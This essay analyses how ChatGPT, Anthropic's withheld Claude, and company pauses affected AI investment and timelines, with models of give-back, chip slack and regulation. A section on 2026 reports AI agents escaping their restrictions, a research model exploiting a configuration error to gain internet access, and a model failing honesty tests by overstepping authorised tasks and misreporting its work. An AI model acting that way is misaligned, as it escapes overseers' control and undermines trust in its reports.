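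DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, so a rival to OpenAI could have produced something like ChatGPT. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's developers, had earlier led OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback, so DeepMind might not have found the method without people from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that someone was always going to use RLHF. As far as he knew, ChatGPT was built by a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano expected that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good even without any earlier work on it. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued strongly enough that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted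 to make useful things.

By the autumn of 2022, Google had LaMDA and Anthropic had Claude, but both companies were keeping their chatbots from the public. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT may therefore have been harder to replace than its training methods. Google's reasons for waiting, such as the threat to its advertising revenue, would have been just as strong in 2023 if no rival had released a popular chatbot.

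Some companies released language models to the public that autumn without a comparable reaction. Character.AI opened its chatbot in September. Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientific text, online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the demonstration within three days, after people criticized its false statements. These cases support Habryka's view that products differ greatly in their effects. He thought a few products account for most of the total effect, so people can easily underestimate the largest.

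Hindsight makes the most successful product look harder to replace than it was. If OpenAI had waited, people might now be crediting Bing or Claude with starting the boom. Christiano saw this as part of a lasting disagreement with Habryka. Christiano tends to explain technological change by fundamentals, such as how capable the models are, while Habryka gives more weight to chance and individual decisions.

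### Two models of what drives investment

Even if ChatGPT had been released later, investment might have caught up. In a 2023 exchange with a critic who thought early releases had shortened timelines by months, Karnofsky described two ways investment could behave. In the calendar-time model, once the excitement begins, only the passing of time brings more money and people into the field. In the capability model, investment depends on the best AI that people can see. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

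Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months later, at the end of February 2023, and still released GPT-4 on 14 March. In the calendar-time model, the boom would start three months later and stay three months behind. In the capability model, people would see less impressive AI for those three months, and then everything would continue as it actually did.

The following figures are invented. In the calendar-time model, monthly extra investment starts at zero and rises by $0.5 billion every month. In the capability model, ChatGPT adds $1 billion a month as long as it is the best AI that people can see.

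| Effect of a three-month delay | Calendar-time model | Capability model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly investment lost at the end of February 2023 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Monthly investment lost in November 2024 | $1.5 billion | None |
| Total lost by the end of November 2024 | About $34 billion | $3 billion |

In the calendar-time model, the loss keeps growing because investment is always three months behind. After $T$ months, a delay of $d$ months has reduced total investment by $b(Td - d^2/2)$, where $b$ is the monthly rise in the rate of investment. In the capability model, the loss stops growing once ChatGPT or something better comes out.

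Karnofsky thought the truth was somewhere in between. Revenue strongly affects investment, and revenue depends partly on how good the models are and partly on how long customers take to adopt them. He also thought image generators such as Midjourney had helped to attract investment, which makes it unclear when the boom began. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, investors valued Jasper, a company that sold writing software based on GPT-3, at $1.5 billion. If the boom had already begun, a delay to ChatGPT would have mattered less even in the calendar-time model.

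If investment follows an equal mixture of the two models and grows at the same long-run rate in both, a three-month delay leaves investment a month and a half behind. The delay to advanced AI would be shorter still. Karnofsky expected most of the progress to come from developers who were active before ChatGPT and had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out.

The critic believed the delay could also be longer than three months, because earlier investment, hiring and use of AI in research all build on one another. Karnofsky replied that nearly all of these things would happen before advanced AI anyway. Starting each of them three months earlier brings the end of the process forward by three months, however much they reinforce one another. An effect of more than three months requires something that would otherwise never have happened. For example, a start-up might raise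 money during the excitement of early 2023 that it could not have raised a few months later, and then make an important discovery that nobody else would have made.

Existing evidence barely distinguishes the calendar-time model from the capability model. Shares that followed AI use most closely also outperformed in weeks without a major release, which fits the calendar-time model, where investment keeps rising as time passes. But investors may have been learning gradually about capabilities that developers had already shown. A long period in which AI models stopped improving would be a better test. Investment should then keep rising for a while if the calendar-time model is right, and level off if the capability model is right.

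### Why each developer can be replaceable while all of them are not

Developers often point out that someone else would build advanced AI if they did not. Each can be right about this even though the group as a whole determines when it arrives. Suppose developer $i$ would reach AGI on date $t_i$. AGI then arrives on the earliest of these dates:

$$T = \min(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n).$$

Suppose five developers would build AGI in 60, 61, 63, 66 and 72 months. If only the leader withdraws, AGI arrives one month later. If only one of the others withdraws, the date does not change, so the five individual effects add up to one month. But if the three leading developers all withdraw, AGI arrives six months later, and if all five withdraw, it doesn't arrive until a new developer builds it.

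In this case, any one of several developers would have been enough, so their individual effects add up to less than their combined effect. The effects of the different causes of AI investment seemed to add up to more than the total increase because several of those causes, such as GPT-3 and Microsoft's money, may all have been necessary.

The calculation changes if developers react to one another. Suppose there are only two developers, which would reach AGI in 60 and 61 months, and the leader would take 5% longer without a close rival. Without the rival, AGI would arrive after 63 months, so the rival brings it forward by three months even though it finishes second.

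Karnofsky's critic thought Anthropic was having this kind of effect on OpenAI. In mid-2023 he saw no other company with released products near their level. He argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a version of GPT-4 that could not use plug-ins or run code. OpenAI now also had to respond to Claude's ability to read much longer texts. He distrusted the argument that others would have done the same, because it relies on knowing too much about what would have happened, and because a successful newcomer shows investors that competition is possible.

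Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but expected it to be small in a field with many competitors, who would pressure one another whatever any one of them did. In mid-2022 he had been more worried that a cautious laboratory would speed up the field by competing, but after ChatGPT he thought one more competitor made much less difference.

There are more strong competitors now than in 2023, which supports Karnofsky's side for decisions made today but does not show that he was right about Anthropic then.

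### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a chance to start the boom before OpenAI did. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when the company was a year old and had about 50 employees, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei knew that a release could make Anthropic rich and famous but worried about the consequences. That summer he decided not to release Claude, and Anthropic used it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

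In a February 2026 podcast, Amodei again discussed the decision to hold Claude back. He said an early release could have pressured other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks, NDTV reported. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months but lost Anthropic its lead in the market.

Whether those months delayed advanced AI depends on which of Karnofsky's two models is right. The calendar-time model implies that if Claude had caused the same excitement in late August 2022 that ChatGPT caused in December, all later investment would have come about three months sooner. Under the capability model, an early Claude would have increased investment only until ChatGPT or GPT-4 appeared. A release by a small, little-known company might not have caused the same excitement, given that even OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to succeed.

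OpenAI may also have learned about Claude anyway. A participant in a later online discussion suspected that somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been so impressed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly in response, though he gave this a probability of only about 30%. If he was right, Anthropic's restraint kept Claude from the public, but the competitor most able to act on the news still learned of it. Another participant thought Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still shown restraint by not racing it to a public release.

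Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. This reasoning fits the capability model, in which a release matters only if it shows people something better than they have already seen. It leaves out the pressure that another capable competitor puts on the leader.

One person who spoke with Amodei in October 2022 understood that Anthropic planned to build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, to stay relevant without adding to the race. Claude 1 and Claude 2 seemed to fit this plan. But in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than GPT-4 on most of the usual tests.

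Amodei said Anthropic had lost the market lead, but by 2026 its revenue was close to OpenAI's. A company can therefore hold back a model for some months and recover commercially, so this kind of restraint costs less than it may have looked in 2022. But Anthropic was also fortunate that investors kept funding it while it had no popular product.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In March 2023, Anthropic planned to go further than delaying a release and commit to developing models above a certain capability level only if they met safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short.

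Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The condition follows from the replaceability argument. In the example with five developers, a pause by the leader delays AGI by at most one month, the length of its lead, and a pause by any of the others does not delay it. If rivals do not react, a company that pauses alone therefore gains the most time when it is well ahead. But every other developer can reason in the same way. If they all pause only when well ahead, none of them will pause when the leaders are close together, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

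In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky said that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, less cautious rivals would be delighted. They would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. A pause by one company could therefore speed up the others.

His critic's argument implies the opposite, because a company with one fewer rival has less reason to hurry. Evidence from other industries slightly favours the critic. Bloom and colleagues found that companies do a little more research when their product rivals do more, so they should do a little less when a rival stops. But the study did not cover cases where a rival's best researchers all become available at once, and in AI that could easily outweigh such a small effect.

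Joint restraint avoids this problem only among the companies that take part. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused, the next strongest developer would determine when AGI arrived. Followers are about four months behind, so the pause would delay AGI by about that long if they kept moving at the same speed. The delay could be longer if followers depend on the leaders' published ideas and on training their models on answers from the leaders' models, since they would then slow down too.

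Amodei called for joint restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the industry's pace, unlike admitting evaluators, requires companies to act together.

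### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, both times after its AI agents had escaped their restrictions. The first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI described a two-week pause in training and new security controls in August. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

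After a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before it resumed training without internet access on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

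OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

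OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing other models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's list of its releases and from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). One date comes from Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and another from 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
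| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon (announced, with limited access) |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
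| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

GPT-6.1 Sol came out within a day of the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said Sol was nearly as intelligent as Astra for programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. Customers who wanted a better model did not have to wait long or go to a rival.

The leading models were also close in price and performance. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI claimed that its model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, and Anthropic itself reported that Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of automation. Because rivals were this close, withholding one model did little to limit the best AI available to the public.

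Rivals had prepared most of these models before OpenAI's pauses, so their releases don't show that restraint by one company achieves nothing. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A company can change a launch date or a price in seven weeks, but it would need far longer to plan, train and test a new flagship model in response to a competitor's difficulties.

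The September pause was also too short to visibly affect progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 3% a week. A developer that loses a week or two falls behind by 3–6% in compute, which nobody could detect from the dates or scores of its later models. OpenAI may have lost even less, because it could prepare the next training run while it worked on security.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic held back. In August, it stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Comparing OpenAI with its rivals as if only OpenAI had paused would therefore be misleading.

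Investors' reactions are no easier to interpret. In late September, OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). By mid-November, Bloomberg gave the valuation as $1.25 trillion and said that OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until the following year, while Anthropic was days away from its own. OpenAI may have become less attractive to investors because of the cancelled release, Anthropic's rapid growth or a change in the wider market.

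Records of what rivals had planned before the pauses would be more useful than the release dates of their models. If Google or Anthropic ordered more chips, brought forward a training run or hired people who left OpenAI because of the delay, the pause helped them catch up. If they spent more time testing their models, OpenAI's caution made it easier for them to be cautious too. Outsiders could see a pause's effect in released models only if it lasted longer than the few months that separate the leading developers.

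## What slows progress again later

A demonstration can bring investment forward by months and still make little difference to when advanced AI arrives, because progress afterwards may be slower than it would have been. Developers may have used up chips, money and easy improvements they would otherwise have had later. Governments and the public may also react to impressive AI by restricting it.

### Using up slack

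When ChatGPT came out, developers had a lot of slack, meaning resources they had not yet used but could quickly put to use. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) notes that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games. Their factories could easily switch to chips designed for AI. Developers also had vast amounts of digital text to train on.

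Ideas can also provide slack, and Christiano compared neglected improvements to dry tinder. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could greatly improve AI, and somebody would make it sooner or later. Christiano therefore guessed, without calculating it from data, that for every day gained from better agents, half a day is lost later.

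Give-back averages zero over all inputs, so if it is positive for software, it must be negative for some other input. Suppose software and chips each account for half of AI progress. If the give-back on a day's worth of early software progress is half a day, the give-back on a day's worth of early chip progress must be minus half a day, so that chip progress eventually brings AI forward by a day and a half. This makes sense if software can catch up within months once companies hire more programmers, while chip supply takes years.

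### A worked example

Suppose AI takes 5% of the world's chip output, its share triples every year, and chip output grows 1.3-fold a year. The yearly supply of chips for AI then grows $3 \times 1.3 = 3.9$-fold a year. These numbers are invented. Now a demonstration doubles AI's share to 10% overnight, and the share goes on tripling. AI reaches each level of yearly supply sooner by the time that supply would have taken to double anyway:

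$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3.9} \approx 0.51 \text{ years, or about six months.}$$

This gain lasts only while AI can still take chips from other uses. AI uses all the world's chips after $\ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ years with the demonstration and after $\ln 20 / \ln 3 \approx 2.7$ years without it. From then on, AI's supply can grow only as fast as chip output. After 2.7 years, AI has the same supply on both paths, so the demonstration does not bring forward any level that AI would have reached after that point without it, and the give-back is 100%.

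Developers can keep using chips they bought earlier, so some advantage remains if what matters is their total stock of chips. If no chips wear out, the path with the demonstration is still about five months ahead after 2.7 years. The lead shrinks to three months after five years and to less than a month after ten.

So far, manufacturers have ignored the extra demand. Suppose instead that once AI takes all the chips, its developers pay for new factories and chip output starts growing $R$-fold a year. The demonstration makes this happen $\ln 2/\ln 3 \approx 0.63$ years sooner, and the lasting gain in years is

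$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3}\left(1 - \frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln R}\right).$$

| Yearly growth in chip output once AI takes all of it | Lasting gain | Give-back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (no response) | None | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 months | 56% |
| 2-fold | 4.7 months | 23% |
| 3.9-fold | 6.1 months | 0% |

Even a moderate response therefore preserves much of the original gain. This also holds if factories take time to build, although the gain disappears for a while. With a two-year delay, AI's yearly supply is the same on both paths between 2.7 and 4.1 years. The gain then returns because manufacturers who received the orders earlier finish their factories earlier. Someone who compared the paths after three years would wrongly conclude that the demonstration had no lasting effect.

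### How much slack is left

By 2025, AI was using nearly all the output of some parts of the chip industry but not of others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's production of the most advanced processors that year, but over 90% of high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS packaging, which joins the memory to the processors.

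In response, packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year. This suggests that most of the gain from a demonstration would last if every part of the chip industry could grow this fast.

Processor production may be harder to expand, and AI is taking over the most advanced lines. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of N3, one of TSMC's newest manufacturing processes, to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. Moving a quarter of smartphones' N3 production to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but manufacturers can do this only until there is no smartphone production left to move.

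TSMC planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for 2026. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* estimates that TSMC could use three or four more factories just to meet current demand. TSMC is cautious because a factory running below 75–80% of capacity loses money, and nobody knows whether new ones would still be full in four years. A demonstration that convinces TSMC that demand will last could therefore have a longer-lasting effect than one that only leads developers to bid for existing chips. The AI laboratories themselves underestimated demand. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that several said they might not have bought enough compute.

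Growth in computing power since ChatGPT is roughly what we would expect if developers had used up slack. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Growth may have slowed further since, but that change is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia's new H100 chip also contributed to the 2023 surge. More importantly, slower growth after a surge is not enough to show give-back. Growth since 2024 would have to be slower than it would have been without the surge, and it may well have been faster.

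Before ChatGPT, some analysts expected growth in training compute to slow even without an investment surge. In 2022, researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI progress could no longer rely so heavily on more compute and would need other approaches. The compute used in the largest training runs still kept growing about fivefold a year. The researchers had underestimated how much more companies would spend and how much manufacturers could expand production.

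Developers can also train larger models by making more use of the compute that already exists, which uses up slack of other kinds.

- They can take a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year.
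- They can train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training for more than about nine months is probably not worthwhile, and developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025–2029).
- They can spend more of their cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To go on increasing it faster than their earnings, they will have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors.

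Developers would have reached these limits eventually without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT made them reach the limits sooner, some of the recent progress would otherwise have happened in the next few years, and growth in those years will be slower than it would have been.

### The momentum objection

Many people believe instead that an early speed-up grows with time because AI progress builds on itself. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that work that advances AI does much more harm than it appears to, and rejects the idea that using up overhangs early makes AI safer. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the post imagined a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which would grow to more than $12 billion after ten years at 20% a year.

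The time gained stays the same even as the extra money grows, just as it does when a breakthrough doubles capability overnight. If total investment would otherwise start at $100 billion and also grow by 20% a year, the discovery puts it about 1.3 months ahead both at the start and ten years later.

The same is true if progress feeds on itself more strongly. Let $C$ be the level of AI capability and suppose the speed of progress depends only on that level, so that $dC/dt = f(C)$. A sudden jump from $C_0$ to $C_1$ then brings every later milestone forward by

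$$\int_{C_0}^{C_1} \frac{dC}{f(C)},$$

which is the time that ordinary progress would have needed to get from $C_0$ to $C_1$. This does not depend on how fast $f$ rises beyond $C_1$. Momentum of this kind can therefore prevent give-back but cannot make the gain grow. For the gain to grow, the demonstration has to bring forward something that takes longer to build up than capability itself, such as chip factories or experienced researchers.

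Christiano knew of the momentum argument but thought that theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed fairly strongly towards give-back. He did not set out the evidence in detail. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Impacts' list of feedback loops, gave several reasons to expect less give-back. AI tools can speed up research, and developers collect usage data from chatbots and learn from each training run. For example, a 10²⁸ FLOP run should go better if the developer did a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier.

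Stein-Perlman, writing about pauses, concluded that a laboratory that stops increasing the size of its training runs is unlikely to catch up fully. The same reasoning implies that a laboratory that starts early keeps part of its lead, even after others can afford equally large runs. He did not estimate how large these effects are.

AI demand has also increased the supply of power, which is consistent with Lovely's criticism of the overhang argument. For example, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions the reopening of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply AI data centres. This weakens Christiano's example, in which laboratories buy every available processor and then have to wait for new factories, because they also order those factories sooner. The worked example suggests both sides are partly right, because growth slows when the slack runs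 out but part of the gain remains.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If progress slows after a surge because the surge used up slack, then slack left unused during a pause should cause rapid catch-up growth afterward. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Each case had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by better inputs. He found no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies.

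The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend before progress paused again. Few people were trying to break the record, so the case provides little evidence about an industry as large as AI.

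Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Heninger looked at Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, because lawmakers fully reversed it. He could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

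One commenter at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger had partly anticipated this, arguing that a pause in AI would also slow progress in chips. AI developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, whereas racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines.

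The other objection concerned warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of battleships until it lapsed in 1936. A reader pointed out that the US Navy's tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and calculated that its aircraft carrier strength grew about eightfold. Aircraft had improved greatly while the navy was building few ships. Heninger found the tonnage data unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that a navy's size depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend, and that the United States would have built many ships after entering the war with or without the treaty.

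Heninger's study is better evidence about pauses than about give-back. He suggested that catch-up growth is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely and a ban makes investors and researchers lose interest. Biologists, for example, stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed most of them a year later under strict guidelines. Neither explanation would apply if OpenAI had released ChatGPT later, because there would have been no ban and the later release could still have caused the same excitement. Lower demand for the input would still apply. Without ChatGPT, chip makers would have had less reason to expand, so a later boom would have had less spare capacity to use.

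### Political reactions

ChatGPT and GPT-4 quickly made the dangers of AI a mainstream subject. In January 2023, when the magazine Asterisk began commissioning articles for an issue about AI, its editors thought their biggest task would be to convince people to take the risks seriously. Within months, The New Yorker and the Financial Times were publishing essays about those risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused. In May, Google said it was still training Gemini.

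Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* describes a study that used the ban to examine how ChatGPT affected programmers, comparing the daily work of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The study concerns people who use AI, so it cannot show whether such bans slow AI development. Google also launched Bard in the European Union nearly four months later than in the United States and Britain, partly because of questions from privacy regulators.

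A developer that delays a product in one region loses some revenue and user data, but can keep training its next model. The same applies to tests that a government requires before release. If a law adds a month of testing to every model, customers get each model a month later, but the delays do not add up from one model to the next unless developers also stop training. A restriction on training itself, or on building data centres, would slow development more directly.

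Governments have so far mainly required developers to disclose information and manage risks. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but did not limit the size of those runs. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers later added duties for developers of general-purpose models. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

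Some governments have already loosened their rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In July 2026 the European Union postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Heninger expected regulations to outlast their original purpose because repealing a rule is harder than passing one. That may be true for technologies whose industries are declining, but AI companies have grown richer and more influential since 2023, and governments fear falling behind other countries.

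Calls for restraint have continued, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 and a similarly titled essay by Amodei two months later. Companies paused some training that year, but only for weeks and after security incidents. There is no clear evidence that the letters or the laws have slowed the development of the most advanced models, though a small delay would be hard to detect. Stricter laws might still follow a serious accident.

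Christiano expected governments to respond more strongly than investors to better information about what AI can do. So far, investors have responded more strongly. Yearly private investment in generative AI grew nearly sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while laws changed what developers must report more than what they may build. He may still be right about the longer term, since lawmakers move more slowly than investors.

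Regulation that follows a demonstration offsets part of the speed-up only if it would have come later or been weaker without the demonstration. If ChatGPT brought both the investment boom and the first AI laws forward by three months, the laws would offset part of the speed-up for those three months, but not after that, because they would have been in force by then anyway.

### Why a later day may be worth more

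Someone who worries about AI risk might accept an earlier arrival date in exchange for slower progress near the end. If an action removes one day now and restores a fraction $g$ of a day later, and a later day is worth $v$ times as much as a day now, the exchange is worthwhile when $gv > 1$. Christiano's guesses of $g = 0.5$ and $v = 2$ give $gv = 1$, which is the break-even point. If chip output doubles each year in response to demand, as in the third row of the table above, $g$ is only 0.23, and a later day has to be worth more than four times as much as a day now.

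Later days could be that valuable for policy. Christiano thought in 2023 that a day of policy work was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, because governments had begun to pay attention, and he expected the value to double several more times. AI Impacts adds that near the end, people should have a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems look like and what can be done about them.

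Christiano illustrated the idea with an imaginary GPT-4 trained for $250 million in 2012, by more researchers using more computers, each worse than today's. He thought this would have made the world safer because developers would already have been using a large share of the world's computing power, so further scaling would have been extremely expensive and easier to regulate. But he thought speeding up AI further in 2023 was probably harmful, because by then society was doing much more to prepare and developers were already on course to scale up by several more orders of magnitude.

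Other work must start early because it takes years. The European Union proposed the AI Act in 2021 and will not apply all of it until 2028, and a doctoral student needs about five years to become an experienced researcher. An extra month just before AGI arrives would do little for legislation or for training researchers.

Some people think the time before language models was worth very little for alignment, because much of the research done then rested on wrong assumptions about how AI would work. On this view, OpenAI did little harm by bringing language models forward, even if AGI also came sooner, because researchers could start useful work sooner too. This argument holds only if useful models came forward by at least as much as AGI. A demonstration that leads companies to build chip factories does not meet that condition, because researchers have less time before the factories open and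 the same models to study until then.

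## Estimates in days, months and years

Published guesses about how much one person, product or company has shortened AI timelines range from a few days to seven years. Most come from online discussions in 2023, and none is based on a measured effect. The guesses also differ in what they remove from history. For example, removing ChatGPT's release leaves GPT-4 in place, but removing OpenAI removes GPT-4 and GPT-3 as well. Some guesses are about when AGI or transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) would arrive, while others are only about when something like ChatGPT would.

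| Who guessed | Removed from history | Date that moves | By how much | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI in 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days | He sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks | It raised AI investment by a few percent and had some other effects |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks | It drew in $10 billion, much of it aimed at AGI |
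| Karnofsky's critic | Anthropic | Transformative AI | 3–5 months | OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner because of it |
| A forum reader in 2025 | The AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom | AI progress as of 2025 | 6–12 months | Other people would have done similar things |
| A LessWrong participant | The AI safety community's influence on the leading laboratories | AGI | Less than 4 years | Latecomers would have had better chips |
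| Another participant | The same influence | AGI | About 5 years | None |
| A LessWrong commenter | OpenAI's bets on scaling and RLHF | Abilities like ChatGPT's | 3–7 years | Few others were in a position to try |
| A critic of Anthropic in 2025 | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years | No other company was ready to spend as much |

### Days and weeks

Christiano later added a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimating how much his own work sped up AI. He guessed that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed it up, but not among the top ten. He put his contribution at a few tenths of a percent of progress in that period. This agrees with his figure of a few days, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He added that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would not have done much harm, because people were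 doing so little to reduce AI risk in 2018.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. If ChatGPT brought timelines forward by 8–16 weeks, as he thought, RLHF brought them forward by at least 4–8 weeks, or about ten times Christiano's estimate of his own effect. Both guesses can be right, because Habryka's covers everyone who worked on RLHF, and Christiano expected that somebody else would have developed it, or something that worked as well, without him.

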